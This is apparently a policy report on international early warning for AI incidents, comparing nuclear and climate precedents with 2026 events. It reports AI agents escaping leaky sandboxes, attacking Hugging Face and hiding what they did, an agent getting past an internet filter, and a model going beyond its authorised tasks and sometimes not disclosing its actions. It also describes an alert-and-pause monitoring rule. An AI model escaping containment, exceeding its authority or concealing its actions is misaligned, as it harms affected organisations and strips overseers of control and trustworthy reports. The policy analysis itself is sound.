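| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same list as California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | None |

The EU's law requires developers to report "without undue delay", without setting a deadline in days. Those deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice. A company can send a short first report, update it at least every four weeks, and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. This is a sensible answer to the objection that quick reports are unreliable, because the first report only has to start an inquiry.

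All three deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or determines that there was one. In the Hugging Face case that was 20 July, so a report would have been due on 23 July under New York's deadline, 25 July under the EU's and 4 August under California's. The attack was already in the news by then, but the public did not know who was behind it. If OpenAI did not discover the Medicare breach until shortly before 10 September, it could have met all three deadlines and the Australian government would still have waited about 12 weeks.

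California's rule may not have covered the attack. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun to cause harm, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents hid what they were doing, and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk was materially higher, and under the law the developer makes that judgement first. The term "significance" in the nuclear convention creates the same problem.

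Reporting triggers based on death or injury are better suited to assigning blame than to giving early warning. An agent breaking out of a test without doing damage may be the most useful event to report, because it reveals a weakness while people can still fix it. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN AI Panel, pointed to aviation and medicine as fields that had learned to manage risk partly through incident reports. Aviation's reports include near misses.

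The last column of the table matters most for an international mechanism. Authorities in Brussels or Sacramento need not pass the reports they receive on to other governments. OpenAI is based in California and Medicare's files are Australian, but no rule in the table would have required either OpenAI or California to tell the Australian government.

### Direct channels between rivals

When an accident in one country affects a rival country, a late or missing message can do more harm than the accident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took up to 12 hours to arrive and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. Operators tested it every hour. The link used teleprinters rather than telephones because written text gives people time to translate and think.

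The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet crews nearby could have mistaken this for the start of an American intervention, so Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why.

After the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, American and Russian officials pursued a more ambitious project to share missile-warning data directly. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would sit together and discuss any launch that appeared on their screens. The idea was workable, since Russian and American officers had done this in Colorado for several weeks around New Year 2000, in case the date change disrupted their computers.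 But the two sides argued over taxes and liability, relations then deteriorated, and the Moscow centre never opened.

China and the United States have had trouble with their existing communication lines. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

Talks on a channel for AI began that same year. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American and Chinese leaders discussed the idea near San Francisco in 2023, but at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, said that Chinese officials naturally saw American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". Both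 governments' interest grew in 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also set up a regular dialogue, due to meet next by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, later described the channel as a way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

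The announcement left practical questions open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an incident and who will staff each end. Experts who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give the operators regular practice, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. But a low threshold would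 also require each government to admit many small failures to its main rival.

It is unclear whether the next round of talks took place on time. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent afterwards stressed an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. The summit was evidently not the promised exchange, because five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that exchange as due in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed the 27th. Neither government appears to have announced that the meeting happened or that the incident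 channel is working.

Even over a working line, a government could share only what it knew. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, raised the case of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, where it is unclear how one government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. In 1967 Washington could explain its aircraft because it had sent them. If the agents of July 2026 had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, and OpenAI had taken just as long to identify them, then for the first nine days nobody in Washington could have told Beijing whose they were. Triolo advises both countries to start by requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The United States has no such federal requirement, and California's 15-day deadline could leave a suspicious government waiting too long for an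 answer.

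## When governments contest the warning

A government can contest a warning by disputing the facts, by denying that the body has any right to issue it, or by accepting the finding but disputing what it obliges anyone to do. Better evidence may settle an argument about facts, but it does little to persuade a government that thinks the UN should not study the subject, or one that accepts the danger but does not want to pay for the remedy. Opponents don't always attack the point that bothers them most, because it is often easier to find fault with a procedure than with the science.

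### Five disputes over climate findings

In November 1995 governments met in Madrid to approve the summary of the physical science in the IPCC's second report. Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed the finding that people were affecting the climate, and the governments agreed to call the human influence "discernible". Benjamin Santer, the American scientist who led the chapter behind that finding, then revised the chapter in response to comments from governments and reviewers. He cut a closing summary, which the other chapters did not have, and several sentences that expressed doubt.

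The report came out in June 1996. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never witnessed "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, made a similar accusation. Both attacked the procedure, but readers who believed them would doubt the finding too. Santer and 40 colleagues replied that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length, and the IPCC's leaders said its rules allowed the changes.

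Seitz was wrong about the science, but a chapter that changed after a political meeting was bound to look suspicious, and the rules on such changes were vague. In 1999 the IPCC rewrote the rules to specify what authors could change after a plenary, and it appointed review editors to check that authors dealt properly with comments. The IPCC strengthened the finding in each later report.

In the 2010 dispute over Himalayan glaciers, the IPCC's critics were right about the facts. The IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change had described the chance that the glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high". The date came from a report by WWF, a conservation charity, which had relied on a magazine interview. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage before publication, but the IPCC published it anyway. When India's environment ministry published a paper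 in late 2009 that doubted the glaciers were retreating unusually fast, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called it "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the date had no proper basis.

The admission came two months after somebody stole and published e-mails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, so it drew far more attention than an error in one paragraph of a long report normally would. In March, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The reviewers judged the process successful overall, but found that some authors had expressed high confidence with little evidence and that review editors needed to use their authority. The IPCC then set up an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. The date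 was wrong, but the broader finding that the glaciers are shrinking held up. A 2019 assessment of the region projected that about a third of the ice would be lost by 2100 even if warming stopped at 1.5 °C.

The 2018 dispute was about what a finding obliged governments to do. They had asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C of warming and approved its summary in October. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The conference works by consensus, so it dropped the paragraph on the report. A week later, its final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion", which did not commit any government to the report's contents.

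The four governments had refused to welcome the report but had not identified an error in it, so the IPCC changed nothing in response. In Glasgow in 2021, these four and other governments used the report's central figures when they recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around mid-century.

Governments have also fought over the timetable for the seventh assessment. In 2028 they are due to complete a *global stocktake*, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The European Union, Britain and many small island states wanted the main IPCC reports to be ready for it. India, China and Saudi Arabia were among those that objected, arguing that a rushed schedule would leave out research from poorer countries and overburden their experts. Four meetings between January 2024 and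 October 2025 ended without an agreed timetable, and the authors began drafting without one.

The objection has some merit, because scientists with little funding and few assistants do need longer. But a delay also weakens the link between findings and decisions, even if no one disputes the findings. If the physical-science report misses the stocktake, governments will have to rely on the 2021 edition, whose newest evidence will be nearly eight years old by November 2028.

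The broadest attack came on 7 January 2026, when President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention, that his administration considered contrary to American interests. The order did not identify any error in the IPCC's reports, and American delegates had approved the summaries of all six assessments. The IPCC has not revised any finding because of the withdrawal. The United States loses its power to delay approval of a sentence in future summaries. The IPCC loses money and official expertise, although observer organisations can still nominate American scientists as authors.

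### Iraq, 2002–03: a correct "no alarm"

In each of the climate disputes, somebody resisted a warning, but in Iraq, governments that were already alarmed rejected an inspectorate's finding that it had no evidence of a danger.

The Bush administration said in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It pointed to Iraqi purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and to reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. That November the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country without notice. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, while a separate UN team looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

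On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites in Iraq, including 21 sites they had not inspected before. They had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. The aluminium tubes fitted Iraq's explanation that it was making artillery rockets, and the letters about uranium from Niger were forgeries. ElBaradei had asked in January for a few more months to finish the work.

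Nine days later the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was "wrong" and that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Cheney's argument was not absurd. The agency really had missed Iraq's programme before 1991. How much a failure to find anything should reassure a government depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a programme if one existed. Suppose that a government starts out 70% sure of a hidden programme, and that inspectors would find one with probability *d* and never report one that does not exist. After they find nothing, the government should put the probability at

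0.7(1 − *d*) / (0.7(1 − *d*) + 0.3).

If *d* is 90%, the probability is 19%. If *d* is 25%, the probability is 64%, so the inspections have hardly changed it. Cheney was in effect using the value of *d* from the 1980s, when inspectors visited only the buildings Iraq had declared. By 2003 they could enter any building, knew the old programme in detail, and had checked the specific claims Washington was relying on. The IAEA published the number of its inspections but gave no estimate of *d*. An estimate might not have stopped the war, since the United States also cited chemical and biological weapons, on which the other UN team still had unanswered questions. But critics would have had to say which part of the estimate was wrong.

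An AI warning body would face the same difficulty whenever it reported that a model seemed safe. A government that wanted to restrict a rival's model could point to every danger that earlier tests had missed. The body would be in a better position if it had already published those misses and what it had changed since.

The dispute over facts also became a dispute over the agency's leadership. The United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei but found little support and dropped its objection, and the Board reappointed him in 2005.

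### The vote on the UN AI Panel

The United States challenged the UN AI Panel's right to speak before the panel had published anything. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly met to appoint the 40 members whom the Secretary-General had proposed, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

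The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was going far beyond its "mandate and competence", according to Newsday (2026), and said it should keep to its core work on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it disliked the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

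The Panel cannot regulate anything and may not recommend policy, so the complaint about its authority is weak if taken literally. But a government that opposes international rules has a reason to object early. The IPCC could not regulate anything either, and governments agreed to negotiate a climate treaty within months of its first report. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios stated the wider aim eight days after the vote, when he said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

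Ukraine shared the American worry about authoritarian influence. It abstained because of the Panel's Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. One member out of 40 could not write the findings alone, and governments cannot amend them. The Panel also has two members from China and two from the United States.

The complaint about how members were selected has more substance. An early draft of the Panel's founding resolution included an independent committee to help choose them. A later draft replaced it with what Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights and technology organisation, called a "more state-centric" process. The Assembly could only accept or reject the Secretary-General's list. Developing countries had also asked for a transparent process. A better process would have deprived the United States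 of a good argument but probably not changed its vote, because Lovelace also objected to the separate Global Dialogue, which has no members to select.

The vote had no immediate effect on the Panel, which met three weeks later and published on time. The more serious loss is the cooperation of the government that has the most influence over frontier developers and that for a time kept British testers from seeing new models. The Panel also needs money, and a large country can weaken such a body by not contributing. When Bengio briefed the General Assembly in June, he described the Panel as independent of any government, but in the same briefing he asked governments to help pay for more in-person meetings.

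### What governments wanted in Geneva

The Panel presented its preliminary report to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. China, the European Union and the developing countries all supported the Panel or the UN's role, but wanted different things from them.

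China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke about the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a focus on helping countries build their own capacity. In February, China's delegate had urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that Jia also wanted countries to be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". China exports AI and competes with American suppliers, so it had a commercial interest in this position as well as a principled one.

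The Group of 77 and China, which negotiates for 134 developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77 (2026)). It welcomed the Panel's report as scientific confirmation that computing power, data and expertise are concentrated in a few places, as developing countries had been saying. It asked for training, technology transfer and finance, and insisted that governments stay at the centre of the process. It supported safeguards and human oversight in general terms, but did not address the Panel's central warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do.

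The European Union came closest to treating the Panel as a source of warnings. In the EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), its representative, Roberto Viola, said that the political debate was outpacing the evidence and that the Panel had to work free of outside pressure. He also mentioned the need for timely information-sharing. But he said that only "rigorous, peer-reviewed, independent, internationally validated evidence" was a solid basis for policy, a standard that early warnings rarely meet. The Panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack relied on company disclosures and an outside investigation less than a month old, so a government that disliked the brief could have cited the EU's standard against it.

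These three statements differed over which of the Panel's facts mattered and what should follow from them, but none disputed the facts themselves. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) describes a similar split in more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's co-chairs later listed four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. None concerned dangerous capabilities or how governments should warn each other.

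The priorities of poorer countries make sense for a government whose hospitals lack reliable electricity. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* notes that a country with little AI in use has little AI risk. That is true of risks from a country's own systems, such as a biased program for awarding benefits, but less true of agents that can reach any network connected to the internet. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, opened Australia's Medicare files. These governments might give a warning more attention if it came with practical help, such as money to secure a hospital's network, because it would then serve their existing development goals.

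### How to report scientific disagreement

People outside government also contest warnings about AI. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for stronger regulation of advanced AI, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on the methods behind today's AI, did not sign.

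LeCun had told Forlini (2026) two weeks earlier, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents were "totally preventable", and he blamed poor oversight and design. He said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity and that talk of extinction frightens the public needlessly. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

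In its September brief, the Panel also blamed poor security, but it considered how companies train agents the more serious problem. LeCun's phrase fits the evidence less well here, because nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company or conceal their activity. But an agent that pursues a test score by any available means can look deceptive without having any lasting aim, and a properly sealed sandbox would have stopped it.

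If bad engineering alone explains the escapes, they should become rare once companies build better sandboxes. If training is also at fault, more capable agents should keep escaping, even from sandboxes that independent security experts have approved. Nobody has yet tested these predictions properly. The incident of 20 September, when an agent got past an internet filter after OpenAI had tightened its controls, fits the second slightly better, but LeCun could reply that the filter was badly engineered too.

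Warnings would also still be needed on LeCun's reading, just as they were for Chernobyl, which was preventable too. If a danger comes from bad engineering, a prompt report lets other companies check whether they have made the same mistake, and they can fix it faster than a flaw in how everyone trains models.

A panel could report such a disagreement by letting an advisory council attach notes of dissenting opinions, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed. That is better than silence, but a minister cannot tell from a recorded objection alone what to do about it. The panel would help more by separating what everyone accepts from the point in dispute, saying how many members hold each view, and naming the evidence that would change their minds. With invented numbers, an entry on the Hugging Face attack might say that all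 40 members agree that weak containment let the agents out, 30 think that training also led the agents to conceal it, and 10 think the logs do not show this. Escapes from independently checked sandboxes would be evidence against the view held by the 10.

Reporting how many members hold each view guards against hiding a minority or exaggerating its size. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a sample of articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, long after most climate scientists had stopped doing so. But a count of members would leave out LeCun's view, because he is not on the Panel. Bengio told the General Assembly that the Panel might set up a way to consult outside experts. The Panel could use this to ask its strongest critics for written objections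 before publishing, and print its answers.

The report should also say which decisions the disagreement affects. A minister who agreed with LeCun and one who agreed with the Panel's majority could both require secure sandboxes and prompt incident reports. They would disagree about whether to slow the training of more capable agents, and only that decision has to wait until the dispute is resolved.

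Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, signed a letter recommending policy, which the Panel itself may not do. The rules allow this because members serve in a personal capacity, but it makes it easy for opponents to present the Panel's findings as groundwork for a campaign. The Panel would be easier to defend if its co-chairs stopped campaigning during their terms, but one of the best-known scientists on the subject would then be unable to advocate publicly for policy.

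### Does government approval buy acceptance?

The climate record suggests that when governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, they are less able to contest the science later but can still contest what it obliges them to do. People who want governments to have a larger part in the Panel's work often make the broader claim that this approval makes the IPCC's findings stick. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the 1.5 °C report. That December, four of them refused to let a conference decision "welcome" the report. They did not go back on the science, but their approval had done little to settle what they had to do about it.

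Approval also did not stop the United States from leaving. Nor did it catch the Himalayan error, because the error was in a chapter and governments go through only the summary line by line. The IPCC recovered by admitting the error, submitting to an outside review and changing its rules.

Tony Oweke negotiated for the developing countries when the UN was creating its AI Panel. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, he accepts that governments can damage a panel's credibility but argues that isolating it from them completely makes its findings irrelevant. He also notes that the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more political. In the AI Panel negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and more in choosing its experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any such role for governments.

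The Panel's first months are a small test of what happens without government approval. The EU and the developing countries praised a report that neither had approved, and the developing countries cited its findings to support their own demands. The United States had rejected the Panel before there was a report to approve. This suggests that governments that liked the findings did not need to approve them first, and that an approval process would not have won over the United States. The evidence is thin, though, because the report named no country as the source of a danger. A harder test would be a finding that traced a danger to one state's companies, or implied that poorer countries should give something up.

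The voting rule also affects who can block or change a warning. Consensus allowed four of nearly 200 governments to block a sentence in Katowice. The Oxford group proposed letting its advisory council revise a report's wording by a two-thirds vote, to encourage political support. Four governments could not block anything under that rule. But if every UN member had a vote, the 134 countries that the Group of 77 and China speaks for would hold 69% of the votes and could rewrite a finding by themselves whenever they stayed united. Under either rule, every warning would also have to wait for a meeting.

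A more promising approach is for governments to approve the rules and leave the individual warnings to the experts. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the procedures for drafting, review and conflicts of interest. Governments could not agree on such rules for the AI Panel, so according to Oweke its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write their own. Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, so the conflict-of-interest rules are especially important. At the February vote, Britain asked the members to agree how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result. If governments endorsed those procedures once, while no warning was in dispute, a government that wanted to contest a later warning would have to show that the Panel had broken them. A hostile majority could still use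 the endorsement to add a slow procedure, such as a month's notice before any brief, so the Panel would do well to publish its own draft first.

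## From warning to decision: triggers and institutional forms

Governments can accept a warning, agree on its wording and still respond years too late. They have formally accepted findings from both the IPCC and the IAEA, so researchers can measure how long the response then took.

### What followed the climate and nuclear warnings

The IPCC completed its first report in August 1990. Four months later the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty, and in June 1992 governments signed the Framework Convention on Climate Change. They did so even though the IPCC had said that unequivocal detection of human influence was unlikely for at least a decade.

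The commitments in the climate convention were modest. The IPCC had calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require immediately cutting emissions from human activities by more than 60%, but the convention only required industrialised countries to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000. Governments agreed the first binding limits in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005 without the United States and set no limits for developing countries.

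Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. They grew by roughly 1% a year in the 1990s and 3% a year in the 2000s, when the IPCC's findings were much firmer. Emissions might have risen further without the treaties, and the European Union cut its own by more than a third. But since global emissions grew faster after the evidence improved, a lack of evidence clearly wasn't what held governments back.

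In the nuclear case, the UN Security Council decides how to respond once the IAEA's Board has reported a breach. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

The IAEA Board of Governors found North Korea in breach on 1 April 1993 and reported it to the UN Security Council the same day. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The United States then negotiated directly, and a deal in October 1994 froze plutonium production for about eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported it again on 12 February 2003, but the Council took no action. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

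With Iran, the Board itself was slow. It had evidence of undeclared enrichment in November 2003 but held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. It made a formal finding on 24 September 2005 and reported Iran to the Council on 4 February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006. The sanctions led to talks and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*), but by then Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

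| Warning | From the start of the problem to an official finding | From the finding to the first binding limits or sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate | 11 years (from Charney's 1979 report to the IPCC's in 1990) | 14½ years |
| North Korea | About 4 years | 13½ years |
| Iran | About 20 years, the last two of them spent negotiating | 15 months |

Better detection would have helped most with Iran, but in North Korea's case the response took longer than detection. If inspectors had exposed North Korea's false declaration in half the time, governments would have gained about two years. They would have gained almost seven if the Security Council had acted twice as fast. Earlier sanctions still might not have worked, since North Korea carried out five more tests after 2006.

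Wasil concludes that enforcement depends on the most powerful states, and gives Syria as an example. The chemical-weapons inspectorate found that Syria had violated the treaty and suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. This is a serious obstacle for AI, because the United States and China produce most of the notable models and both have a veto. The Council could not be expected to sanction either country if an AI agency reported it for violations.

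### Does a visible accident produce agreement?

Many people who work on AI governance expect governments to act after a *warning shot*, an accident bad enough to make a larger danger believable but not itself a catastrophe. Such an accident makes the risk less abstract because it harms real people. Press coverage then makes it politically harder for leaders to do nothing, and officials who already have a proposal can get it adopted before attention fades. The political scientist John Kingdon described such moments as windows that open when a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable political mood coincide.

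Chernobyl is the best example of a crisis prompting governments to act. Within five months of the explosion, they had adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and a second on helping each other respond. The ozone hole is another example. Chemists warned in 1974 that refrigerant and aerosol gases could destroy the ozone layer, but governments did not agree to limit the gases until September 1987, 28 months after British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

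Other accidents produced much less. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, but governments signed no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan. When Switzerland later proposed a binding rule on reactor design, governments adopted a declaration instead. The World Health Organization's members took more than five years from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States did not join.

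The largest demonstration was the bombing of Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. For a few years, leaders seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The plan failed because of growing hostility between the powers, concerns about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union also saw it as a way to make the American lead permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed 22 years later, once both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

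The successes had two advantages. First, much of the work was already done. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents a year before Chernobyl, and governments had signed a framework treaty on ozone two months before scientists reported the hole. Second, the Chernobyl conventions asked very little of their parties. A convention on preventing reactor accidents took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. With so few cases, all of them famous, nobody can put a probability on how governments would respond to an AI accident. But these cases suggest that an accident can speed up an agreement that officials have already drafted and that doesn't ask much of the strongest states.

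An AI accident might also be a poor warning shot. Radioactive fallout led investigators to Chernobyl within days, but the Australian government did not learn that an OpenAI agent had opened Medicare files until 84 days after it happened. If several governments suspected each other of a serious attack, they might speed up their own military AI work before anyone had established that the incident was an accident.

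### What the 2026 incidents triggered

The fastest responses to the incidents of 2026 came from OpenAI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let individual projects resume once it had checked them. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, which *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) attributed partly to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in OpenAI's own framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

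OpenAI said in a post that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its standards, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI also decided when it had met those standards, and it restarted the large run on 28 August.

During the pause, OpenAI adopted a rule for its monitoring system. Software examines the activity of models that use tools and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

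In the 20 September incident, the alert came 15 minutes after an agent in training got past an internet filter, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied to this run, the software met its target, but staff missed theirs by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training, tests and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further safeguards.

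Three days after reporting that incident, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks and sometimes failed to disclose what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), a standard OpenAI had set itself. By December, AISI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

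No international rule required any of these pauses or set conditions for ending them. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, but that power is of little use against a model still being trained in California. OpenAI found the problems, chose the remedy and judged whether it had worked. It acted within hours or weeks, far faster than any treaty body has. But outsiders had no way to check its judgement, and its competitors had no obligation to pause too.

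Governments responded more slowly and only with voluntary measures. In September six companies signed a White House safety accord with no formal enforcement mechanism, and the United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel. In November Guterres asked governments for a framework within a year. So far the incidents have followed the pattern of earlier warning shots, leading to quick, easy steps but no binding agreement.

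### Proposed institutions

The main proposals for an international body differ in whether it would assess evidence, inspect companies, collect incident reports or order a halt.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argued that no single assessment body could be both inclusive and fast, and recommended two. Many governments care as much about AI's benefits as about its dangers, so a report that they all support has to cover both, which takes time. A report limited to peer-reviewed research also misses the newest company data. The UN would run a broad assessment over several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists outside the UN would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Possible hosts for the yearly assessment were the network of national AI safety institutes (whose future was uncertain),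 the OECD (which excludes many countries) and the International Science Council (which has weaker funding).

Governments instead created the UN AI Panel, which reports every year and controls its own content, much like the International AI Safety Report. The world therefore has two fairly fast, scientist-led assessments and no slow one that governments approve. The speed is useful, but neither assessment does what Pouget and colleagues thought the UN could do best, which was to make governments treat the findings as their own.

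The Oxford group's design would have combined both jobs in one panel. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a council of 40 states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The council would approve the experts and the annual report, because the group expected governments to take more notice of a report they had approved themselves. If all 40 states voted, 27 would have to approve the report, so 14 could block it.

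For early warning, the most useful part of the design is the level below the council, where four working groups would cover risks, social impacts, access to AI, and development. Any of them could publish an urgent report as a preliminary draft once two-thirds of its members agreed, without waiting for the council. Company representatives would meet the experts at least three times a year. The designers thought companies would share more through a regular process, though companies would still choose what to share.

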